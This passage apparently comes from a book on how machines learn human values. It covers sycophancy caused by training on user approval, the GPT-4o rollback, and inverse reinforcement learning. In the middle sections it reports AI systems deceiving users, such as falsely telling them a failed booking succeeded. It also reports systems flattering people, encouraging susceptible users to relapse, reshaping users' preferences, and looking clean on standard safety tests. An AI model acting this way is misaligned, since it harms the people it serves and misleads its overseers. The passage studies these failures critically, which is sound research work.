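He accepts that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. But he argues that they also expected the second task to be hard, and GPT-4 had made it look much easier. People could describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it was good, and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's. An AI that merely understood values might lie or keep quiet, but GPT-4 gave its judgements openly.

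For Hibbard's plan, this would mean replacing the smile recogniser with a language model that evaluates whole outcomes. A current model would almost certainly distinguish molecular smileys from happy people and label wiring someone's face an atrocity. It would therefore reject both of Yudkowsky's nightmare scenarios if someone described them accurately, which is a big improvement on counting smiles.

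Barnett says he isn't claiming that GPT-4 cares about human values. Yudkowsky replies that caring was always the point. In a note he later added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he says the essay was about how complicated human values are, not whether a superintelligence would struggle to understand or predict them. The complexity matters because someone has to build all of it into the machine's goals.

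This answer is right to distinguish knowledge from motive, a difference the con artist who preyed on the widow also illustrates. But it doesn't refute Barnett's narrower claim. If developers can consult a good judge of outcomes, they have a much better training target than they had in 2001, though they still have to make the machine pursue it.

The judge, a language model, could also be wrong about outcomes that another machine has chosen because they score highly, even if it answers sensibly about ordinary outcomes. Something like this may have happened on a small scale with RLVER's simulated users. The machine might also describe its plans to the judge in misleading terms.

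A year later, Barnett restated his argument in terms of behaviour. He recalls that around 2015, many people interested in AI safety imagined a machine that would follow instructions too literally, with disastrous results. Asked to make as many paperclips as possible, for instance, it would turn everything into paperclips. Today's language models usually do what their users mean. This is evidence of good behaviour as well as good prediction, but almost all of it comes from conditions in which people can still correct the model, and Yudkowsky expected even Hibbard's machine to behave well under those conditions.

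Training on human writing might also make a machine more likely to care about what people care about. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that it does, "but this doesn't help much". They compare it to asking a million monkeys with typewriters for the first act of *Hamlet* instead of the complete works of Shakespeare, which is far more likely to succeed but still hopeless. The comparison assumes what they need to prove, because monkeys type at random, while developers repeatedly correct a model's behaviour towards what people want.

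They also give a more worrying example from real systems. Some models seem to work at keeping psychotic people psychotic, even though the same models could presumably explain why that is harmful if asked in the abstract.

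## When pleasing people differs from serving them

A person's approval of an answer is how much they like it when they judge it. Approval and welfare usually go together, which is why training on approval works as well as it does. If a man asks how to descale his kettle, the answer that pleases him is the one that works. But approval and welfare can differ when the person can't check the answer, when the truth is unpleasant, or when the benefit comes after the rating, and all three apply to the man with chest pains.

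Suppose, with invented numbers, that he rates the assistant's reply out of 100 as soon as he reads it. Reassurance gets 80 and a warning to go to hospital gets 40, so training favours reassurance. Now suppose he gives his rating a month later instead, and that there was a 10 per cent chance he was seriously ill. If he was well, he still gives reassurance 80, and he gives the warning 75 because it cost him an evening in a waiting room. If he was ill, the warning saved his life, and he gives it 70 after a rough month. Reassurance would have killed him, and the developer enters a 0. The averages are:

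- reassurance: 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 = 72
- warning: 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 70 = 74.5

The delay reverses the ranking only because someone chose to score a patient who dies as 0. Dead patients can't submit ratings, so if the developer averages only the ratings received, reassurance scores 80 and ranks first again.

Even a score of 0 for death may be too high. If the chance of serious illness is 5 per cent, reassurance averages 76 and the warning 74.75, although most people would gladly give up an evening to avoid a one in twenty chance of dying. The developer would have to score death below −25 for the warning to come out ahead. Ratings cannot provide that number, because it is a judgement about how bad death is compared with a wasted evening.

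### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. The company began withdrawing the update within days because it was too sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they liked to hear at the expense of truth or of their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

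OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, such as those to the model's memory of past conversations, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial alone. User ratings therefore probably contributed to the sycophancy, but OpenAI did not say how much.

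OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model looked good, but none of those it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and launched, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The user trial was very unlikely to correct the problem with the training, because OpenAI took users' approval as a sign of success in both.

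### How agreeable advice affects people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on requests for personal advice. Some of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them.

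The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a quarrel from their own lives and discussed it with a model for eight turns. The researchers set the model to either endorse or disapprove of what the person had done. People whose actions the model endorsed rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also thought the replies were better, trusted the model more, and rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to return to it.

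The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproval making people contrite rather than endorsement making them stubborn. The researchers also heard only one side of the real quarrels, so some of the people who were reluctant to apologise may have done nothing wrong.

The other two experiments avoid the second problem. Participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum, on the side the forum had judged wrong, and still rated the endorsing reply higher. A reward model trained on their ratings would learn to score it higher too.

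### Training a model to sound warm

Sycophancy can also increase when a model isn't rewarded for winning approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their content. They then trained five models to imitate the warmer replies, and asked both the original and the retrained models questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

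The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average when the questions came without any personal remarks. The difference grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down says he thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and tells him he is right. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average for plain questions.)

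Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, matter-of-fact versions of the same replies. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so retraining alone does not explain the errors. The warm models had also lost little general ability, since four of the five did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

The result depends on what counts as warmth. An earlier version of the work, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions for rewriting the replies. The rewritten messages were supposed to sound like someone's "closest and most supportive friend", with plenty of reassurance and validation of the user's feelings. A model trained on thousands of reassuring replies might well start reassuring people about their mistakes. The experiment is good evidence that this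 common kind of warmth reduces accuracy, but a brisker kind, such as a good nurse's, might not.

In one of their experiments with imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies and found that a warm, human-like style did not significantly change people's judgements of the quarrel. This is compatible with the other result, because training a model to sound friendly can change the content of its replies, even if a friendly tone alone may do little to mislead a reader.

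### Finding the users who reward bad advice

A model trained on user feedback can treat different users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again. Some would approve if the chatbot encouraged them.

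The chatbot learned to encourage users like this within a few rounds of training when they were the only users. When they made up only 2 per cent of users, it still learned to encourage them but gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why such a small group matters. Suppose 98 users out of 100 give a thumbs-up only to good advice, and the other two give one only to encouragement. Giving everyone good advice earns 98 thumbs-up. But a chatbot that can tell the users apart can earn all 100 by encouraging those two and advising the rest well, so training pushes it towards treating them differently. A developer who watched only the average rating would see a small improvement.

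In another setting, an assistant tried to book something, such as a flight, and the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers also had a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, and it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but this finding is still a reason not to treat a model's stated concern for the user as evidence of its motive.

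Language models played all of these users, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harmful behaviour. The researchers usually described these susceptible users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier for it to identify, but the targeting also occurred without that description. Nobody knows how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to relapse, but the experiment suggests that targeting can develop even if few people do.

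Standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target 2 per cent of users, which is a reason for caution about the latest measurements. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports an audit by the AI company Anthropic of two of its recent models. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower scores mean less sycophancy, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and its predecessor, Opus 5, averaged 1.77, each over about 4,000 automated investigations.

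Both scores are low, which suggests that developers can limit obvious flattery. But Anthropic was assessing its own models, and an average can hide a rare failure. If 98 per cent of conversations scored 1.5 and the other 2 per cent scored 6.5, the average would be 1.60. The audit's definition of sycophancy is excessive praise, agreement or contrition that the user did not ask for, which would not obviously include lying about a booking.

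### Changing what people want

A machine can also raise its score by changing what users want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than continually encouraging her to eat well, and she ends up eating badly and feeling content.

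Carroll and colleagues express the problem by letting a person's scores depend on her state of mind, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. If the person scores each step as she is at that moment, the machine's total reward is

U = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the machine's action, sₜ₊₁ is the next situation, and R_θₜ is the score given by a person in state of mind θₜ. The machine's actions can affect her next state of mind as well as her situation, so it can raise its score by turning her into someone who gives higher scores.

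Their example is Bob, who hates conspiracy theories. If a system shows him some, he scores that step at −100, but he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores each later step of conspiracy theories at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, ten steps of conspiracy theories score −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. The total is negative after one step, zero after two and positive from the third onward.

Scoring every step by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, because ten steps of conspiracy theories would then score −1,000. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would score highest by keeping him one, even if he would otherwise have grown out of it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either allowed influence that people wouldn't want or was so cautious that the system would often score highest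 by doing nothing.

Some influence of this kind is welcome. Suppose a girl hates her first piano lesson and scores it at −100, then comes to love playing and scores the next nine at +100. Her total is the same as Bob's. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story while keeping its mathematical structure can make the machine's influence seem desirable. We therefore cannot tell education from manipulation by the scores alone.

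Asking people afterwards doesn't settle the matter either, since Bob and Alice are both satisfied. Requiring their agreement beforehand is too strict, because the girl would have refused piano lessons, and some people who are glad they quit drinking resisted all help at first.

It is more useful to ask how the influence works, because influence is closer to education when it depends on whether the resulting belief is true. A doctor who shows the man with chest pains an abnormal heart trace changes his mind with evidence, and she would tell him something different if the trace were normal. Alice's assistant would soothe her whether or not her arteries were healthy.

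But an assistant can manipulate people with true statements too. When Williams and colleagues filtered their training data to stop the booking assistant from lying, it learned to discourage people from booking. It might ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in that weather. The weather may well have been terrible, but the assistant had learned to mention it so it didn't have to tell the user that the booking had failed. The user would probably be annoyed to find that out.

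Another useful question is therefore whether the influence would still work if the person knew how it worked and what it was for. A piano teacher can explain her methods to the girl and her parents without spoiling the lessons. These two questions won't settle every case, since parents shape their children's tastes with praise that isn't always deserved. But we can't answer either question from a rating.

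### Which harms come from the reward itself

Using people's reactions as the reward risks some of these harms, however carefully developers measure those reactions. A smile or a rating reflects how someone feels at the time, so a system can earn the same reward by helping people, deceiving them or changing their tastes. As with Hibbard's machine, better emotion recognition doesn't fix this, because a man who wrongly believes his flight is booked really is pleased.

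Thumbs-up buttons and the clicks that recommendation systems try to increase also have this problem. Emotional reactions may be somewhat worse, because people often smile without thinking, whereas they have time to think before pressing a button.

The GPT-4o episode had more to do with careless use of user feedback than with the feedback itself. OpenAI misjudged how to weight its reward signals and did not test the result well enough. Returning to the earlier version restored more balanced replies, even though OpenAI had used feedback from users before.

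The warm models' errors were also avoidable in principle, but they did not come from emotional reward. Those models learned by imitation, and nobody scored their replies for approval or accuracy during training. The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested are harder to classify because the study measured how sycophantic they were but not why.

### Remedies and their limits

Developers could collect ratings later. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawn update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Later ratings should help with false reassurance and imaginary bookings, which people eventually discover. But after a month it is hard to know which of a hundred replies made someone better off, and developers have to decide how to score people who never give a rating.

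Waiting also gives a system more time to benefit from changing people, as in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues argue that, under fairly weak conditions, maximising people's moment-to-moment scores over a long enough period always creates an incentive to influence them. A shorter period can create different incentives to influence them, so no single period solves the problem.

Another option is to have a third party judge the conversation. Williams and colleagues used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but not reliably. In the therapy setting, the judge removed most of the problematic conversations, but the chatbot learned to behave harmfully from borderline cases it let through. In the booking setting, filtering replaced the lies with discouragement, which is harder to detect. Today's models would probably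 make better judges than GPT-4o-mini, but a judge that sees only the conversation can't check facts outside it, such as the condition of the man's heart.

Developers can give a judge or a model explicit principles about what to avoid. Williams and colleagues gave their judge a list of principles, but it did not clearly outperform other kinds of judge. They also mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total. The therapy chatbot remained almost as harmful but looked better on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. OpenAI already had a written principle against sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update. Principles help only if training and testing enforce them. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch.

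Developers could also train for warmth and accuracy together. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding both, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They did not test either idea, and the results would depend on how a developer combines the two goals. Suppose a reply's reward is the average of its warmth and accuracy scores, each from 0 to 1. A kind but mostly wrong reply that scores 1.0 for warmth and 0.4 for accuracy gets 0.7, while a cooler, more accurate reply that scores 0.4 and 0.9 gets 0.65.

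A developer could avoid this by giving no credit for warmth unless the answer is correct. That requires someone to know the correct answer, which is possible for a medical question but much harder when a woman asks whether to forgive her brother. The man with chest pains is one of the easier cases. A good reply would acknowledge that he is frightened and tell him to get help now.

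## Inferring values from what people choose

Smiling or giving a rating takes almost no time or effort, but many choices require people to give something up. A woman can walk to work along the main road in 10 minutes or through the park in 15. If she walks through the park every morning, she gives up five minutes a day, so an observer can reasonably guess that she likes the park. Economists have inferred preferences from choices since at least the 1940s, and machine learning researchers have developed their own version of the idea.

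### Reinforcement learning in reverse

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards are consistent with a person's behaviour if that person plans perfectly. The reasoning goes like this:

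1. The program learns what each action leads to and records what the person does.
2. It considers a possible reward function, which gives each situation a number.
3. It calculates how much total reward the person's behaviour would earn under that function, and how much the alternatives would earn.
4. If an alternative would earn more, it rejects the function.
5. It chooses one of the functions that remain.

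Suppose the woman loses 1 point for each minute of walking and gains g points for each minute in the park. The road scores −10 and the park scores −15 + 15g. She takes the park, so −15 + 15g must be at least −10, which means g is at least 1/3. It could be 0.34 or 50. Her choice is also consistent with nothing mattering to her, because a reward of zero everywhere gives every route the same score and so fits any behaviour.

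Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes the person's behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out rewards that are all zero, but it is only a heuristic. For the woman's walk, it would favour the largest g the program allows, so a mild liking for the park would look like a strong one.

Watching her in different conditions works better. If a new footbridge cuts the road route to 5 minutes and she switches to it, −15 + 15g can be at most −5, so g is between 1/3 and 2/3. But one mistaken choice can spoil the calculation. If she once took the road before the footbridge opened because she was half asleep, only g = 1/3 would fit all her choices, and the program would have to conclude that she had no preference between the routes at that time.

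A machine can copy a skill without learning the expert's true reward function, the standard by which the expert judges results. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that their program would perform about as well as the expert it watched, as measured by that reward function, even if it never recovered the function itself. But to act for someone in situations she has never faced, a machine needs to know more about what she was trying to achieve.

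### A chooser who makes mistakes

Later researchers mostly assumed that people choose well but not perfectly. In their usual model, the probability that someone picks an option is proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably she picks what she values. With two options, A and B, this gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

If A is worth 1 point more than B, she picks A 50 per cent of the time when β is 0, 73 per cent when β is 1, and 95 per cent when β is 3. Reward models use this formula with β set to 1, so training on human comparisons already relies on a theory of how people make mistakes.

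A person's mistakes can help an observer infer how strong his preferences are. If a man always chooses tea over coffee, we learn that he prefers tea but not by how much. If he chooses tea 73 per cent of the time and we know that β is 1, we can infer that tea is worth 1 point more to him.

The formula treats mistakes as random, so they should even out over many choices. But people often make the same mistake repeatedly, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that this biases the inference. Consider a smoker who wants to quit but accepts 90 per cent of the cigarettes he is offered. With β set to 1, the formula implies that accepting is worth ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 points more to him than refusing. Seeing him accept another thousand cigarettes would make the program more confident in this mistaken conclusion.

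Researchers usually give β one fixed value for everybody's feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying it to account for cognitive bias. A lower β makes a comparison count for less. If two answers have equal scores, a comparison with β at 0.2 changes those scores a fifth as much as one with β at 1. Lowering β seems sensible when raters may have been swayed by a confident tone, but a developer first has to work out which comparisons are biased.

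The formula also assumes that people know exactly what each option is worth to them and make mistakes only in choosing. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) criticises this assumption and studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning. A woman who has just moved to a new town knows little about its restaurants, so her early choices reflect ignorance as well as taste. An observer who waits until she knows the town may see her go only to her favourite, and so never learn how she ranks the others. The paper finds that an observer can recover all her preferences only if she also gives some indication of how she ranks the worse options, which she may not do even once she is good at choosing.

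### Someone who wants to be understood

So far the person has ignored the machine watching her. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two problems with this setup. A robot that adopted its owner's reward as its own would learn to want coffee for itself, when it should want her to have coffee. Making coffee efficiently is also a bad way to teach someone to make it, since a good teacher would stop to show where she keeps the spare beans.

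The proposed solution is a game for two players, a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, which depends on a number, θ, that only she knows. The robot starts with a range of guesses about θ and revises them as it watches her. Because its reward depends on getting θ right, the robot has a reason to ask questions and the person has a reason to teach, even though neither behavior is built into the game.

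In one example, she wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and makes two items. Then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples:

- If she makes two staples, they are worth 1.02 to her. The robot infers that she probably likes staples much better, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9.
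- If she makes one of each, they are worth 1. The robot infers that she likes both about equally, and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. A robot that assumed her choice was simply the best one for her at that moment would conclude that she had no preference. That conclusion is slightly wrong, but it leads the robot to do what she wants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a map with good and bad areas. An expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, while a teacher visited other good areas too. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of rewards, the robot did better after watching the teacher. It learned best when it assumed the teacher was moderately reliable. It learned nothing if it assumed she moved at random, and if it assumed she was perfect, too many different rewards predicted the same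 route.

No real people took part, and they would be harder to learn from. The theory assumes that the person knows θ, but the man with chest pains may not know how he would weigh a risky operation against a few more years with his daughter. The mathematical solution also assumes that the two players have agreed on how to interpret each other, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit is unrealistic. For example, the robot would misread the woman if she made one of each because she had run out of wire for paperclips.

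*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve these games that also relaxes the assumption that the person is rational. But the robot still needs some model of how the person chooses.

Developers could also change how people choose so that their choices fit the machine's model of human choice. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments that did this, including one that trained people and one that changed the question they answered. Like teaching someone to speak clearly to a voice assistant, this need not change what they want. However, if the training suggests which answer is better, the machine will learn the trainers' preferences.

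### Learning generosity from a cooking game

Children pick up some of their generosity from the people around them. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tested whether a program could do something similar with inverse reinforcement learning. They recruited 190 White and 110 Latino adults in the United States to play a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*.

Each player controlled a chef who put three onions in a pot, waited for the soup to cook and delivered it for 10 points. The participant's chef stood close to the onions. A second chef had to walk much further to get them, and called for help whenever he passed the participant's kitchen empty-handed. The participant could leave him an onion on a small bridge between the kitchens, but this used up time in a 60-second round. The participants didn't know that the second chef was a bot.

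In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The participants then played a round on the harder side, where half of them met a bot that gave them onions. When they returned to the easier side, those who had received help shared significantly more than before, while the others hardly changed how much they shared.

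The researchers used 2,958 recordings from the first round, each showing what a participant did after picking up an onion. In 476 of them, the participant gave the onion away. For each group, the program learned a reward function as follows:

1. It started with an arbitrary reward function based on 18 numbers describing the game, such as where the chef was and whether the other chef had an onion.
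2. It used reinforcement learning to train a simulated chef to earn as much of this reward as possible.
3. It compared how often the simulated chef and the real participants ended up in each situation.
4. It raised the reward for situations that the participants reached more often than the simulated chef, lowered it for those they reached less often, and repeated the process.

On a scale where having onions in one's own pot was worth 1, the program trained on Latino participants assigned a value of 0.27 to the other chef having an onion, compared with 0.08 for the program trained on White participants.

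The researchers then applied both reward functions to six new kitchens without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in some kitchens and more in others. The function learned from Latino participants gave relatively more reward for sharing in every kitchen. This goes beyond copying the participants' choices, because they had never played in those kitchens.

In the final test, each program managed some money, with irregular income and expenses, and could donate one unit at a time to a poorer agent. The program lost a point whenever it ran out of money. The one with the Latino participants' numbers donated more often.

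This last result is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers decided by hand that "other agent has onion" should become "other agent has the resource", so the program did not discover the link between onions and money itself. It also had to learn the donation game from scratch using the old reward numbers. Once it received 0.27 instead of 0.08 for the other agent having money, it was almost bound to donate more.

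Nobody tested whether the participants would donate in this pattern. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing this, and cite a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. People's generosity with onions may likewise be a poor predictor of their generosity with money.

Participants who shared also gave up only points, since everyone received the same pay however many soups they made. The researchers didn't ask why people shared or kept their onions. Someone who never shared might have been selfish or following the instruction to make as much soup as possible.

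The two groups also overlapped a great deal. The standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary, was 0.28 for Latino participants and 0.21 for White participants, around twice the difference between the averages. Group membership explains only about 4 per cent of the variation in sharing. The groups differed significantly only in the first round.

Men shared more than women, and the effect of gender was about twice as large as that of ethnicity. Men made up 48 per cent of the Latino group but only 22 per cent of the White group, so the programs probably learned some of the gender difference as a cultural one. Oliveira and colleagues report that Latino participants were still significantly more generous as a group.

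Rajesh Rao, the study's senior author, suggests in a University of Washington article about it that a company could fine-tune its AI to a culture's values before deploying it in that culture. Even if the culture's norms deserved copying, such a system would have very little information about any particular user. A machine that observed one person for long enough could gather that information, but it would still have to infer the reasons for her choices.

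### Three explanations of one habit

Suppose a player shares on 20 per cent of the occasions when she could. According to the model of the fallible chooser,

β × (value of sharing − value of keeping) = ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39

There are two unknowns and only one equation, so several explanations fit:

| β | Value of sharing minus value of keeping | What she is like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.39 | She prefers keeping and usually acts on it |
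| 0.5 | −2.77 | She strongly prefers keeping but makes more mistakes |
| −1 | +1.39 | She prefers sharing but reliably does the opposite |

Watching her for another 10,000 rounds would measure the 20 per cent more precisely, but all three explanations would still fit. This is a failure of identifiability, which means that no amount of such data could single out one explanation.

The difference between the first two rows is often harmless. If β is the same for all her choices, halving it doubles every difference in value and leaves her ranking unchanged. But the difference matters when a machine compares people. If two players both share 20 per cent of the time, but one has a β of 1 and the other 0.5, the second dislikes sharing twice as much. It also matters if one person chooses more carefully at some times than at others.

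The third row is much worse, because it reverses what she wants. A machine that accepted it would make her share every time. Testing her in new situations wouldn't help either, because changing the signs of both β and all her values leaves their product the same in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove something more general. They split a person into a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns what she wants into what she does. For any behaviour and any reward function whatsoever, some planner connects the two. For instance, here are three absurd explanations of the woman who walks through the park:

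- She wants nothing, and would walk through the park whatever she wanted.
- At every moment, she wants to do exactly what she is doing.
- At every moment, she hates what she is doing, and she always does what she hates most.

All three explanations predict her behaviour perfectly. Scientists normally choose the simplest theory that fits, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. By that measure, the absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be, because each adds only a line or two to a full description of what she does. A sensible explanation and its exact reverse are also about equally simple, because the reverse only adds a couple of minus signs.

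Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it has to describe human error in detail. In one experiment, people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to include such effects. Armstrong and Mindermann present this claim as a conjecture, and their proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right answer is very short. Even without the conjecture, simplicity wouldn't distinguish a person's values from their opposites.

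### Assumptions that help

Hardly anyone would believe the woman hates the park. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observing behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions, and they don't think their result is a reason for despair.

The most obvious assumption is that people usually choose what they value, so β is positive. This rules out the player who reliably does the opposite of what she wants and the woman who hates everything she does. The assumption is very reasonable, but it is too general for the smoker. He may choose his food, friends and work sensibly and still reliably go wrong with cigarettes, so a machine needs to know where he makes mistakes.

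Psychology can supply part of the answer. Some programs infer particular known biases, such as giving too little weight to the future, together with a person's preferences. Another approach is to study how people plan in tasks where their aim is already known, and then assume that they plan similarly elsewhere. The researchers who paid observers according to a simulated taxi's earnings took the same approach to facial expressions, since the payment gave the observers a known aim. But the assumption can fail, because someone who plays chess well may still manage money badly.

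A machine might also examine how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and stays in the game against a confident Bob. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is in love with him, thinks from his confident manner that he has the better hand, and hopes to flatter him by losing. Her reasoning differs between the two cases even though her move is the same. To use that difference, a machine would have to know which processes in her brain concern cards and which concern Bob, and working that out requires assumptions too.

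### Could regret settle the matter?

Emotions can provide evidence about a person's values that their choices don't. *Normative assumptions*, a post on how to distinguish values from biases, proposes regret as one source of this evidence. If the smoker says every night that he wishes he had refused, we have some reason to count his smoking as a mistake. The post distinguishes regret about an outcome from regret about one's own decision, and only regret about the decision suggests a mistake. A man who loses a sensible bet may be sorry about the money without thinking that he chose badly.

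Suppose a machine initially assigns the player who shares 20 per cent of the time a 5 per cent chance of wanting to share but reliably failing to, and a 95 per cent chance of preferring to keep her onions. After the game she says, "I should have helped." If 60 per cent of people who wanted to share would say this, but only 10 per cent of those who preferred to keep their onions would, Bayes' rule raises the chance that she wanted to share to 24 per cent. But people also express regret to seem kind. If 40 per cent of those who preferred to keep their onions would say the same thing, the chance rises only to 7 per cent.

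The machine cannot work out from her choices in the game which of these percentages to use. It might ask her whether she meant what she said, but then it would have to decide how far to believe her answer, since people who can choose badly can also misdescribe their feelings. Regret therefore helps only if the machine already assumes something about when people's regrets are sincere.

Sincere regret can also mislead. A woman who leaves an unhappy marriage may feel guilty for years because her family taught her that divorce is shameful. The man with chest pains will not regret staying at home if he dies that night. A machine designed to minimise regret could succeed by persuading people that their decisions had been fine, so it would have the same incentive to manipulate them as one designed to maximise smiles.

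The post also considers when feelings count as part of a person's values. If a random number made people pay more for an item, nearly everyone would call that a bias. If people paid more to a seller who complimented them than to one who insulted them, opinions would be mixed. If the exchange were broadcast, paying less to the rude seller would seem quite rational, because the buyer's dignity would be at stake. We tend to treat an influence as part of someone's values when it involves emotions that matter in the story they tell about themselves.

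This is a plausible account of how people make these judgements, and it gives emotional intelligence a useful role, because a machine that understood pride and shame could rule out many silly explanations of a choice. But the post admits that people's stories about themselves are inconsistent and that different cultures would resolve the inconsistencies differently. *Why we need a theory of human values* adds that choices, stated preferences and regret might all imply different values in extreme and unprecedented situations. In ordinary life they usually agree well enough for a machine to check one against another.

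### Choices that don't fit on one scale

All these methods assume that a person's options have values on a single scale, which isn't always true. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people's preferences can be circular. Suppose a man is comparing three flats, the smallest at £900 a month, the middle one at £950 and the largest at £1,000. He likes more space and ignores differences of £50, so he prefers the middle flat to the smallest and the largest to the middle one. But £100 seems a lot to him, so he prefers the smallest to the largest. No set of scores can reproduce all three choices.

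Combining several people's choices loses more information. Suppose a company drafts a blunt, a balanced and a soothing reply to a customer. In one group of raters, half rank the replies in that order, best first, and half in the reverse order. In a second group, half rank them balanced, blunt, soothing, and half in the reverse order. If each rater compares just one pair, every comparison in both groups splits evenly, and a reward model will give all three replies the same score. Yet nobody in the first group ranks the balanced reply last, while half of the second group does. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal such a mixture of tastes, and that raters would have to rank at least three replies.

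People also sometimes have no preference to reveal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) distinguishes two reasons. Two options may be so similar in value that a person can't tell them apart, and forcing her to choose produces more or less random data. Or she may have no ranking because the options matter to her in different ways.

Suppose a woman can't decide between a job abroad and staying near her ageing mother. Raising the salary by £500 a year probably wouldn't settle it, though it would if the two options were worth the same to her. The model of the fallible chooser can't represent this kind of indecision. If she would pick each option half the time, the model gives them equal values, and a machine that relied on it would choose the job abroad for her if it paid £500 more.

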